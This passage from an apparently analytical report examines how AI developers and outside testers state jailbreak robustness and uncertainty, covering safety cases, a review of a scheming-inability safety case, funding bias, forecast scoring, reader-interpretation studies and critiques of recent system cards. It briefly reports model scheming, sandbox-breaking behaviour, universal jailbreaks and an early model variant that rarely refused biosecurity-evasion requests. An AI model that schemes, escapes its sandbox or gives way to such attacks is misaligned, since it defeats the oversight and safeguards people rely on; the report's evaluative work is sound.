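Some people who have tried to assign such figures decided not to publish them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett and a different group of co-authors reviewed an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They gave no point estimates in their main findings because the probabilities would have been "highly subjective", the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the test tasks represented real abilities. Instead, they rated the tests' support as "moderate" for the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak" for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. Jailbreak tests likewise support narrow claims better than broad ones.

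The arithmetic also gives more thorough work a lower score. If an expert splits a 95% premise into two necessary parts and gives each 95%, the guaranteed figure drops to 90%, although the system has not changed. A developer could raise its score by leaving doubts out. Barrett and colleagues (2025) discuss manual adjustments to correct for this, but these are subjective, and someone who wants to release the model can adjust too generously. The study used Assurance 2.0, whose creators recommend probabilities mainly for less critical systems.

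Entering the numbers may take less work than people fear. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, found that six published arguments averaged 370 parts, and estimated that assigning confidence to one of about that size would take 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. But they assumed, rather than measured, an average of five minutes to assess each item of evidence. If each item took an hour, the evidence in their model would take 132 hours on its own. The DeepMind review took about four person-months and still didn't produce an overall figure. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) likewise describes its worked safety case, for a company called RobotCorp, as too immature for an assessment of confidence.

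A more basic objection is that people who write safety cases are trying to show that a system is safe. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case from 2004–05, but one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, said the safety case had missed obvious risks and belonged to a culture of "paper safety". Greenblatt expects something similar in AI. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that an emphasis on safety cases would make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published the post, would have developers release a risk report compiling the relevant evidence on catastrophic risk, whether it suggests the risk is high or low.

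Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence of risk, from the start of development until the system is retired. They fault AI safety cases, which mostly try to justify a finished model just before release. They are right about the difference, but the Nimrod case came from an industry with long experience of safety cases, so following established practice isn't enough. The two proposals are also compatible, since Greenblatt suggests developers could include both a safety case and criticism of it in the risk report.

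Confidence figures are most useful inside the organisation, for finding the premise that most needs work. Two of the DeepMind reviewers found that weighing the evidence formally made them examine it from different angles, even though the outputs weren't directly useful. Outside readers learn more from the weakest premise and the reason for doubting it than from a combined percentage, which depends heavily on unmeasured correlations.

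### Who gains from which answer

Reassuring results help developers sell their models. Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn that confirmation bias could lead a developer to test for a dangerous ability with tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. Developers can also gain from dramatic warnings, since a model that sounds too dangerous to release also sounds very capable. Clymer and colleagues quote two warnings from early 2025. OpenAI reported that its models were close to its high-risk threshold, and Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic later activated those safeguards. Because they are costly, this is some evidence that its warning was sincere, though it doesn't rule out a marketing benefit.

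Security vendors attract customers and researchers attract readers by breaking well-known models. But outside testers have a motive to soften their criticism, because they often need the developer's permission to test a model before release. Bengio and colleagues note that most initiatives to manage AI risks remain voluntary, so in most places a developer can choose not to invite a critical tester back.

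All of this is a reason for suspicion, but a motive doesn't show that a result is wrong. To find evidence of bias, readers have to compare a claim with the data behind it. Cisco's "collapse" and Anthropic's "over 1,000 hours" both went further than the data, in the publisher's favour. But the UK government, which had no model to sell, also made AISI's results sound too reassuring. Other results went against the publisher's interest. Nvidia's model came last on a tracker that Nvidia had helped to build, and OpenAI reported AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6. These few examples can't show how common bias is or how large its effects are.

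Medicine has better measurements of how funding affects results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Studies with industry sponsors were 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness (95% interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the independent studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

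The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for poor methods and were more often properly blinded, so the difference must have other causes. Sponsors may choose weak comparison treatments or withhold bad results, or they may pay mainly for trials of products that are likely to work, which wouldn't be bias. The 27% figure can't be applied to jailbreak tests, but a developer's test can likewise be competently run and still tend to favour the developer, because the developer chose the attacks, the budget and the comparison model. Nobody appears to have done a similar review for jailbreak tests. Such a review would have to compare many results from developers and independent testers on the same models, with equal budgets and the same success criterion.

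### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Stopping rules fixed beforehand** prevent testers from continuing until they get a result they like. Suppose a system's true attack success rate is 3%. A round of 100 independent prompts will produce no successes about 5% of the time, which is the error rate that a 95% zero-failure bound allows. A developer that runs up to five rounds and stops at the first with no successes has a 22% chance of getting such a round, which reduces the bound's confidence level from 95% to 78%.

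Evidence from medicine suggests that registering a trial's main outcome in advance makes a favourable result less likely. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Afterwards, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. A stopping rule doesn't have to fix the number of tests. AISI has released optstop, a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This is much safer than stopping when the result is good, although a run of early refusals can make an estimate look stable too soon.

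**Publishing every round** addresses selective reporting, for which the evidence of harm is strong. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared journal articles with the records of the US drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 were presented as positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when 51% had. A developer that publishes only its last round of red teaming leaves readers in the same position. Publishing every round doesn't help with tests that the developer chose not to run.

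**Blind judging** reduces the effect of the judge's expectations. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues compared assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received with assessors who didn't, across 21 trials. Those who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by an average of 36%. This is good evidence because both groups assessed the same trials. People who grade jailbreaks could work without knowing the model, the developer or the automated judge's verdict. FAR.AI's labellers rechecked only the replies on which they and the judge disagreed. It would have been fairer to have new people relabel a random sample without seeing the earlier labels. Blinding will be imperfect because experienced graders may recognise a model's style.

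**Independent testers with publication rights** address the developer's commercial interest and its blind spots. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, for example by using outside partners, so that the two groups don't overlook the same weakness. The right to publish matters as much as independence, because a tester who has signed a non-disclosure agreement can't publicly correct a misleading summary.

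The evidence for this remedy consists mostly of examples. The DeepMind reviewers found serious gaps, including counterexamples to the assumption that ordinary staff can't cause severe harm under normal oversight. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million within 45 minutes, without any stealth. However, the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and no second team with a neutral brief reviewed it for comparison. Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that the biases of developers and critics largely cancel out, as those of opposing lawyers do in court. That requires both sides to have similar resources and information, but developers usually have far more of both.

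**Joint studies by people who disagree**, or adversarial collaborations, stop each side from choosing the test that suits it. The parties agree on a design, and on what each possible result would mean, before they see any data. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and Amazon could have agreed in advance on a fresh set of programs for comparing the technique with weaker models. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a related approach in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After long discussions, the concerned group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%, but the project identified future evidence that would change some participants' minds. A joint study is therefore a good way to find out what people disagree about, but it may not bring them closer together. Jailbreak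 disputes should be easier to resolve, since a test can often settle them within weeks.

**Structured elicitation** is meant to stop a group from following its most senior or most confident member. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models as the experts, giving 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini different professional roles and running up to five rounds on each of 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts, meaning that they were closer to how often the events actually happened.

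This is weak support for using such a panel on jailbreaks. The questions were general, and a panel can be well calibrated while giving cautious answers that barely distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. When Barrett and colleagues asked the panel about eight possible flaws in the cyber safety case, it rated seven of them between 62% and 73% likely. Ten repeated runs varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points, so the method is repeatable, but that doesn't show the estimates are accurate, because 50 copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge. The panel also gives more weight to experts who change their answers least, which rewards stubbornness as well as knowledge. Human panels can have shared gaps too, but organisers can at least choose people with different training and employers.

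### Scoring past claims

The most direct check on an expert is a record of earlier forecasts. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if a claim held and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a developer makes ten robustness claims with 90% confidence, and seven hold. Each claim that held adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each that failed adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The score is

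(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25.

If the developer had said 70% each time, it would have scored (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, the same as the developer's 90% claims, which were therefore no more informative than a coin toss by this measure. To score well below 0.21, the developer would have needed to give higher probabilities to the claims that held than to those that failed. For example, giving 90% to the seven that held and 40% to the three that failed would have scored 0.055.

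Ten forecasts are too few to show that someone is overconfident. If each had a 90% chance of being right and they were independent, seven or fewer would be right about 7% of the time. With 30 forecasts, the chance of the same share or fewer being right (21 or fewer) would be only 0.2%. Few developers release models often enough to collect 30 forecasts quickly at one per release, but they could make several about each model, covering different domains, attackers and dates. Forecasts about the same model would tend to be right or wrong together, so 30 of them would provide less evidence than 30 independent ones.

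No developer or testing organisation appears to have published a scored set of forecasts about jailbreaks. The closest example is Anthropic's forecast that Fable 5's safeguards would withstand several days of expert attack, but it did not include a probability.

A forecast can only be scored if its author has said what would count as a failure and who decides. A developer could write:

"On 1 January 2027, we estimate a 40% chance that by 30 June someone outside our company will demonstrate a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on this model. A universal jailbreak here means a single method that gets harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in our published test set. A university laboratory that we do not fund will decide whether a demonstration counts. If one does, we will score the forecast as a success for the attacker even if we have since fixed the weakness."

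## Experiments on how readers understand uncertainty

A developer that publishes a 40% forecast needs readers to understand it as 40%. The developer may also worry that admitting doubt will make readers trust it less. Psychologists have tested both concerns, mostly with official statistics, health figures and climate reports.

### Ranges, hedges and trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence on trust. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, people read a short text containing a figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty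 and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The table pools the four online experiments. Each effect is the difference from the group that saw only the figure, divided by the standard deviation of individual answers (Cohen's *d*).

| | Range beside the figure | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

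If ratings follow a bell curve, about 71% of the people who saw the number alone trusted it more than the average reader of the verbal statement did. For the range, that share is 56%, and 50% would mean no effect.

The verbal statement didn't indicate how large the uncertainty was, so the result supports stating the size of the uncertainty more than it supports avoiding words. Single-word hedges before a figure, such as "estimated" or "around", had almost no effect on how uncertain readers thought the figure was.

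People with negative views of immigration trusted migration figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. On the BBC site, readers saw an unemployment rate of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" as slightly more uncertain than 3.9% alone, with no detectable loss of trust in the figure or the statisticians.

Later work mostly agrees. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). Adding a range to a hospitalisation rate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement detectably reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, the effects on trust were similar for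 current deaths and for forecasts. This is relevant to robustness claims because most of them are partly forecasts.

An average effect can be near zero even when people react in opposite directions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies of environmental risk in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

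Ranges may also do little harm to trust because readers barely take them into account. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, perceived uncertainty didn't change significantly. In the UK study by Kerr and colleagues, people who read a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 thought it no more uncertain than people who saw no range did. A developer therefore can't assume that readers will treat "43% (16% to 70%)" very differently from "43% (40% to 46%)".

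### The climate panel's probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses words to express how likely its findings are, each defined as a range of probabilities. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at an American university what probability the IPCC meant to convey in each of 13 sentences containing these words. Some volunteers saw only the words, although half of this group could open the IPCC's table of definitions. Others saw a numerical range beside each word.

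| Term | Panel's definition | Median answer, word only | Median answer, word and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the strong terms as closer to the middle of the scale than intended, especially "very unlikely". Some of the low-probability sentences contained double negatives, which could have confused them, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

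Printing the range beside the word reduced the share of readers' best estimates that fell outside the panel's definition from 53% to 41%. Being able to consult the table of definitions helped less. It raised the share of readers' ranges that fell entirely within the definition from 6% to 14%, excluding "more likely than not".

A larger study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), repeated the comparison in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. Printed ranges raised the share of correct readings from about 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely", with smaller gains for the milder terms. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people who saw only the words took "very likely" to mean about 70%. Readings also vary between countries. In *Lost in translation?*, Chinese readers' interpretations were much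 further from the panel's definitions than British readers' were.

Printing the numerical range doubled correct readings of the strongest terms, but about two thirds of readers still gave an answer outside it. That figure makes the errors seem larger than they are, because an answer of 88% for "very likely" counts as wrong in the same way as an answer of 50%. The medians in the table better show the size of the errors.

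An organisation could instead redefine the words to match ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built new scales from American readers' answers and tested them on British and Australian readers. Between 40% and 50% of readers' interpretations fitted the new scales, compared with about 26% for the panel's scale. Part of the gain comes from wider ranges, since "very likely" starts at 65% or 75%, depending on the method, instead of 90%.

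Wider categories are a poor fit for jailbreak risk because "very unlikely" covers both 5% and 0.05%, which can call for opposite decisions about whether a developer should add an extra filter. These experiments didn't test "exceptionally unlikely", the panel's term for probabilities below 1%.

The introduction to *Verbal probabilities* notes that people interpret the same probability word differently depending on how severe the consequences are. Readers may therefore take "unlikely" to mean one probability in a system card's section on biological weapons and another in its section on abusive language. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the EU's food safety authority (EFSA), finds that the research unanimously criticises using probability words without numbers.

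### Phrases that point one way

"There is a small chance that the attack will work" and "It is unlikely that the attack will work" can both describe a 10% probability, but the first draws attention to success and the second to failure. Adding "because" to each sentence shows the difference, since the first then calls for a reason why the attack might work and the second for a reason why it might not.

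Psychologists call this property *directionality*. *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* explains that most probability phrases are either positive, suggesting that something will happen, or negative, drawing attention to the chance that it won't. A bare number has no fixed direction, but the sentence around it can give it one. In their 2025 paper on safety cases, Barrett and colleagues note that a risk that "will happen 10% of the time" may seem more likely than one that "will not happen 90% of the time". They recommend the first wording because the second may encourage risk-taking. That is reasonable for a warning, but always using the more worrying wording in a report would make it err towards alarmism. Giving both halves ("10 of 100 attacks succeed and 90 fail") avoids the choice.

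No published experiment appears to have tested the stock phrases of jailbreak reports, so what follows is inference from the studies above.

The statement "No universal jailbreak was found" is negative and probably leads readers to think that none exists. Its only hedge is the word "found", and if "estimated" is too weak for readers to notice, "found" may well be too. But even after 1,000 hours without a success, the next team can still have a sizeable chance of finding one, so readers are likely to overestimate how well the model resists attack.

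**"Cannot rule out"** draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen. It also resembles the verbal statement that made readers trust the source somewhat less in van der Bles and colleagues' work, since it expresses doubt without giving its size. If readers interpret the phrase as a probability closer to 50% than intended, as they do with "very unlikely", a developer who means 2% could leave many of them thinking of 20% or 30%.

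**"Every model can be jailbroken"** doesn't define what counts as a jailbreak. Budescu and colleagues warn that people who agree on the probability of a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents may still disagree about the forecast because they differ over what counts as large and abrupt. Similarly, one reader of the jailbreak claim may imagine a teenager getting weapon instructions in ten minutes, while another imagines a team of specialists getting a single mildly harmful answer after a week. The word "every" may also lead readers to think that all models are about equally weak, which the tests contradict.

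### Confidence in the evidence and probability of the event

Suppose two developers each report that 3% of attacks succeed, with a 95% interval of 2.4% to 3.7%. The first has checked its judge against human labels, and an outside team has repeated its test. Neither is true of the second. The first result deserves more confidence, but the intervals are the same because they account only for sampling error.

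The IPCC uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. It rates confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the strength of the evidence and how far scientists agree. It uses likelihood terms, such as "very unlikely", for the probability of an event. The IPCC can therefore have "high confidence" that an event is "very unlikely".

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) asked experts who contribute to the reports what range of probabilities they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely". The experts gave wider ranges when the term came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence". This is sensible, since weaker evidence leaves more values plausible, but it means that a confidence label changes how people read the probability beside it. The paper also cites interviews in which some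 IPCC authors treated the confidence and likelihood scales as interchangeable.

The panel's guidance tells authors to state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. Applied to jailbreaks, that rule would suppress most forecasts, and readers would then supply their own numbers. It seems better to publish the estimate with its weakness attached, and one sentence can do both:

"We estimate a 20% chance (plausible range 5% to 45%) that a skilled outside team with 100 hours would find a universal jailbreak that gets this system to help with cyberattacks. We have low confidence in this estimate because it relies on one red team that tested an earlier version of the filters."

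The 20% is the probability of the event, while "low" rates the evidence behind that estimate. The reason at the end lets readers see what would improve the estimate, which they couldn't learn from the label alone.

### What does not carry over from climate, health and official statistics

The findings on trust in the source are the least safe to apply to AI developers. Government statisticians aren't selling a product when they report the unemployment rate, and the BBC's readers already rated their trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7 on average. When a company selling a model reports a wide range, readers may see it as candour or as evasion, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

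Attackers also respond to what developers publish, so a report that describes a weak filter may lead more people to attack it. A hospitalisation rate doesn't change because someone reads it. Research on how to describe climate or health risks therefore can't settle how much detail a jailbreak report should contain.

These studies also do not show that a clearer statement leads to a better decision. They measured trust, perceived uncertainty and numerical interpretations, mostly among members of the public who read a sentence or a short article. Someone choosing a model for a hospital reads more and has more at stake. The finding most likely to apply to such a person is that different people attach different numbers to the same word, because researchers have found this in many languages and among both experts and the public.

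### Experiments with AI risk messages

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment, with 500 American adults. One group of 116 saw only the usual disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example from a health conversation. Everyone then looked at the same five chatbot conversations about health.

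The cards lowered average trust in the models from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (*d* = −0.45), and cards about health lowered it more than general ones. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model, although Zhou and colleagues had expected them to. Average confidence was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be chance. Explaining why models make mistakes had no clear effect on either trust or confidence.

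People who knew more about AI did report more confidence after reading the cards than with the disclaimer alone. This result came from one of 15 exploratory tests of how effects varied between people, and 15 independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 54% of the time. It needs to be replicated. The study also measured how confident people felt, not whether they relied on the model at the right times, so a warning that made people more confident in bad decisions would have counted as a success.

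Other recent studies are less relevant to this question. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), developers gave a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits a usability score of 67, compared with 59 for a full report. The 235 participants also included compliance experts and members of the public, some of whom found the card too simple for complex decisions. Readers can find a card easy to use and still come away with the wrong probability.

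*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. The results show that a persuasive event can shift people's estimates substantially, but not whether the new estimates were more accurate. The audience had chosen to attend, so the general public might react differently.

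None of these studies tested a statement about resistance to jailbreaks, and no published experiment appears to have done so with policy staff. A simple experiment could randomly assign each reader one of three descriptions of the same red-team result: "no universal jailbreak was found", "we cannot rule out a universal jailbreak", or a numerical bound. Readers would then estimate the chance that a skilled team could break the system in 100 hours, and say whether they would approve it for a particular use. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used similar random assignment to give AI experts one of four passages about technology.

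An experiment would need about 390 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between two versions (*d* = 0.2). Recruiting that many is easy among the public but very hard among regulators. With 65 readers per version, an experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.5 or more, which is close to the effect the verbal statement had on trust in the number.

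## What safety documents say and how to write them better

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins its chapter on robustness on page 13 and its assessment of dangerous capabilities on page 71. Journalists and customers who don't have time to read that far will rely on the summary at the front, so its wording largely determines what they believe about the model.

Summaries also go out of date quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. Fable 5.2 came out only 69 days after Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

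### Claims to be as robust as an earlier model

Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had called the cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 "comparably robust" to those on Fable 5.1. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection in its launch materials for Gemini 3. Readers learn very little from these comparisons unless they know how robust the older model was.

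"As robust as" takes a lot of evidence to support. A small test will miss most differences between two systems, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that they are equal. The developer has to choose the largest worsening it would accept and then show that the true change is smaller, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test. Suppose both versions give way to 2% of attacks and the developer wants to rule out a rise of one percentage point. It accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a version that is one point worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is equally robust. The number of independent attacks it needs on each version is about

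(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 2,400.

A model's resistance to attack can decline over several releases even if each one passes its test. If each release may be up to 20% easier to break than the last, the fourth release after the original could be about twice as easy to break as the original (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). Medical statisticians call this biocreep. A developer can avoid it by also comparing each release with one fixed older version, or by publishing absolute rates.

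Jailbreak success rates for two versions of a model also can't be compared unless both are measured against the same list of prohibited help. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 will find vulnerabilities in source code for any user, which Fable 5's safeguards were meant to restrict. Most of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June was help of this kind, so most of the same replies from Fable 5.1 wouldn't count as jailbreaks.

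Help Net Security also reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. TecAdmin describes these as blocks on legitimate requests, while Help Net Security just calls them blocks. The difference matters because a fall in all blocks could include attacks that the safeguards now miss. Suppose Fable 5.1 made 1,000 blocks, 50 of which stopped real attacks. If Fable 5.2 made 450 blocks on the same requests, it could have stopped all 50 attacks or only 10, and the reduction would be 55% either way.

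### Adjectives and changing criteria

In the summary of its Fable 5 card, Anthropic wrote that breaking the model's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The card also forecast that the safeguards would hold for several days against top experts, which gives a much better idea of the difficulty and would have fitted in the same sentence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's safeguards as "strong" and gives this as the reason the company can offer the model to everyone. Readers need to know how strong the safeguards are to check that decision.

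Anthropic has also changed which kind of jailbreak it reports not finding. For Fable 5, it said that testers had found no *universal* jailbreak. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the summaries state that Anthropic hasn't found evidence of a *critical-severity* jailbreak. A jailbreak can be universal without being critical, for example if it works on every request but only a specialist can use it. If "critical" means the top level of Anthropic's draft severity scale, the newer statement would also be true if testers had found any number of jailbreaks one level down. Readers therefore can't tell from these statements whether anyone found a universal jailbreak in the newer models.

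The Opus 5.5 summary is more informative about the model's behaviour in conversation. Anthropic reports that the model did better than before in multi-turn tests about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Someone who runs a social network can act on this difference, which an average over all topics would have hidden.

### Three summaries in one grid

The table compares the paragraph on cyber safeguards in Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5, the paragraph on jailbreaks in OpenAI's overview for GPT-6 Astra, and the opening summary of SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, tested the model for OpenAI. "Not stated" refers only to these passages.

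| | Anthropic on Opus 5.5 | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Not stated | Internal and external testers, automated attackers | SecureBio's team, using a benchmark |
| Budget | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but gives dates |
| Success criterion | "Critical-severity" jailbreak | Not stated | Model does not refuse |
| Intervals | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
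| Judge error | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Failed rounds | Not stated | Mentions earlier jailbreaks, without a count | An early variant rarely refused |
| Outside testing | Not stated | Yes, testers not named | Yes |
| Version retested | Not stated | Astra, with old jailbreaks and new automated attacks | Updated launch candidate |
| Expiry or review date | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

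The empty rows are the easiest to fill. One sentence could give an interval, an error rate and a review date. A summary can also include the budget. OpenAI's overview for GPT-5.6, for example, reports 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search.

OpenAI also writes in that overview that it designed its protections so that, even if an attacker completes one step towards harm, "safeguards will still stop the model from allowing severe harm". This is a design goal, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a test result. AISI's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, some of which let the model complete long cyber tasks, are evidence that the design didn't always achieve this goal.

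According to the overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse more often when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. Astra therefore has at least two levels of robustness, and a red team with flagged accounts could face a stricter system than an attacker with a new account. Anyone reporting a success rate for Astra should also say whether the testers' accounts were flagged.

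OpenAI was unusually direct in writing that it had adjusted the GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". The blogger thezvi quotes this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, approves of the plain wording, and adds that the change only partly mitigated the problem. To judge the fix, readers would need to know how large the regression was and how the adjusted models compare with GPT-6 Astra.

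OpenAI came closer to a complete claim in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which is about outsiders training their own model on another model's outputs. It reports the average success rate of automated, adaptive attacks that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning: 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. It identifies the attacker, the goal and both systems, but not the number of attempts. If the 0.2% came from one success in 500 independent attempts, the 95% interval would be 0.04% to 1.1%. With ten successes in 5,000, it would be 0.1% to 0.4%. The model and the safeguards both changed, so the two figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

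### Results before and after safeguards

FAR.AI argued in 2025 that developers should publish results from both before and after they apply safeguards. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrate why. SecureBio tested the same underlying model with all its production safeguards, with the separate biological classifiers turned off, and with neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards.

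SecureBio received access on 26 October. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening, which earlier models had refused. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request in the benchmark. Versions with production safeguards had refused them throughout, so testing only the production system would not have revealed the problem.

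The weakness mattered because the model's own refusals are a second layer of protection. Suppose classifiers miss 5% of harmful requests. If the model refuses 95% of those, 0.25% of all harmful requests get an answer. If it refuses almost none, nearly 5% do, which is about 20 times as many, even though the classifiers perform as before.

SecureBio tested OpenAI's fix on the same benchmark that had revealed the problem, which gives weaker evidence than a new search for ways around the fix would. Its account, which includes dates, is still more useful than a single final score because readers can see what failed, what OpenAI changed and which version SecureBio tested afterwards.

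A list of outside testers can also mislead readers about what was tested. Help Net Security reports that AISI, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 before release. Testing an underlying model for dangerous behaviour is different from trying to break the safeguards on the public version. A developer should state beside each tester's name what that tester tried to do.

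### What reviewers can and cannot check

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed transparency, verifiability and reporting practices, and did not evaluate the models. This kind of review can find that a developer omitted the number of attempts, but not a failed round that the developer never mentioned. A very transparent card may also describe a system that is easy to break.

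For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has outside experts grade companies on several aspects of safety. A company's grade combines evidence on many subjects, so it is poor evidence about any single robustness claim.

Critical readers can find faults that a checklist misses. Anthropic decided that its latest model hadn't reached certain danger thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi responds by asking, "What results would have changed Anthropic's mind?" The same question applies to robustness. If a developer would have called its safeguards "strong" after any plausible test result, readers learn nothing from the word.

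He also objects to how Anthropic treated a threshold for AI doubling the pace of its research. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, so he argues that the company couldn't confidently place itself below 2. He cites METR's estimate of about 1.9 times, possibly up to 3, although that was for a later internal model. He is right that the interval matters, because a reader who saw only 1.88 would think the speed-up was below the threshold, when the interval includes values above it.

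A review like this reflects one person's reading and choice of evidence. Two reviewers could make it more reliable by filling in the same grid separately and publishing the cells where they disagreed.

### What the law requires

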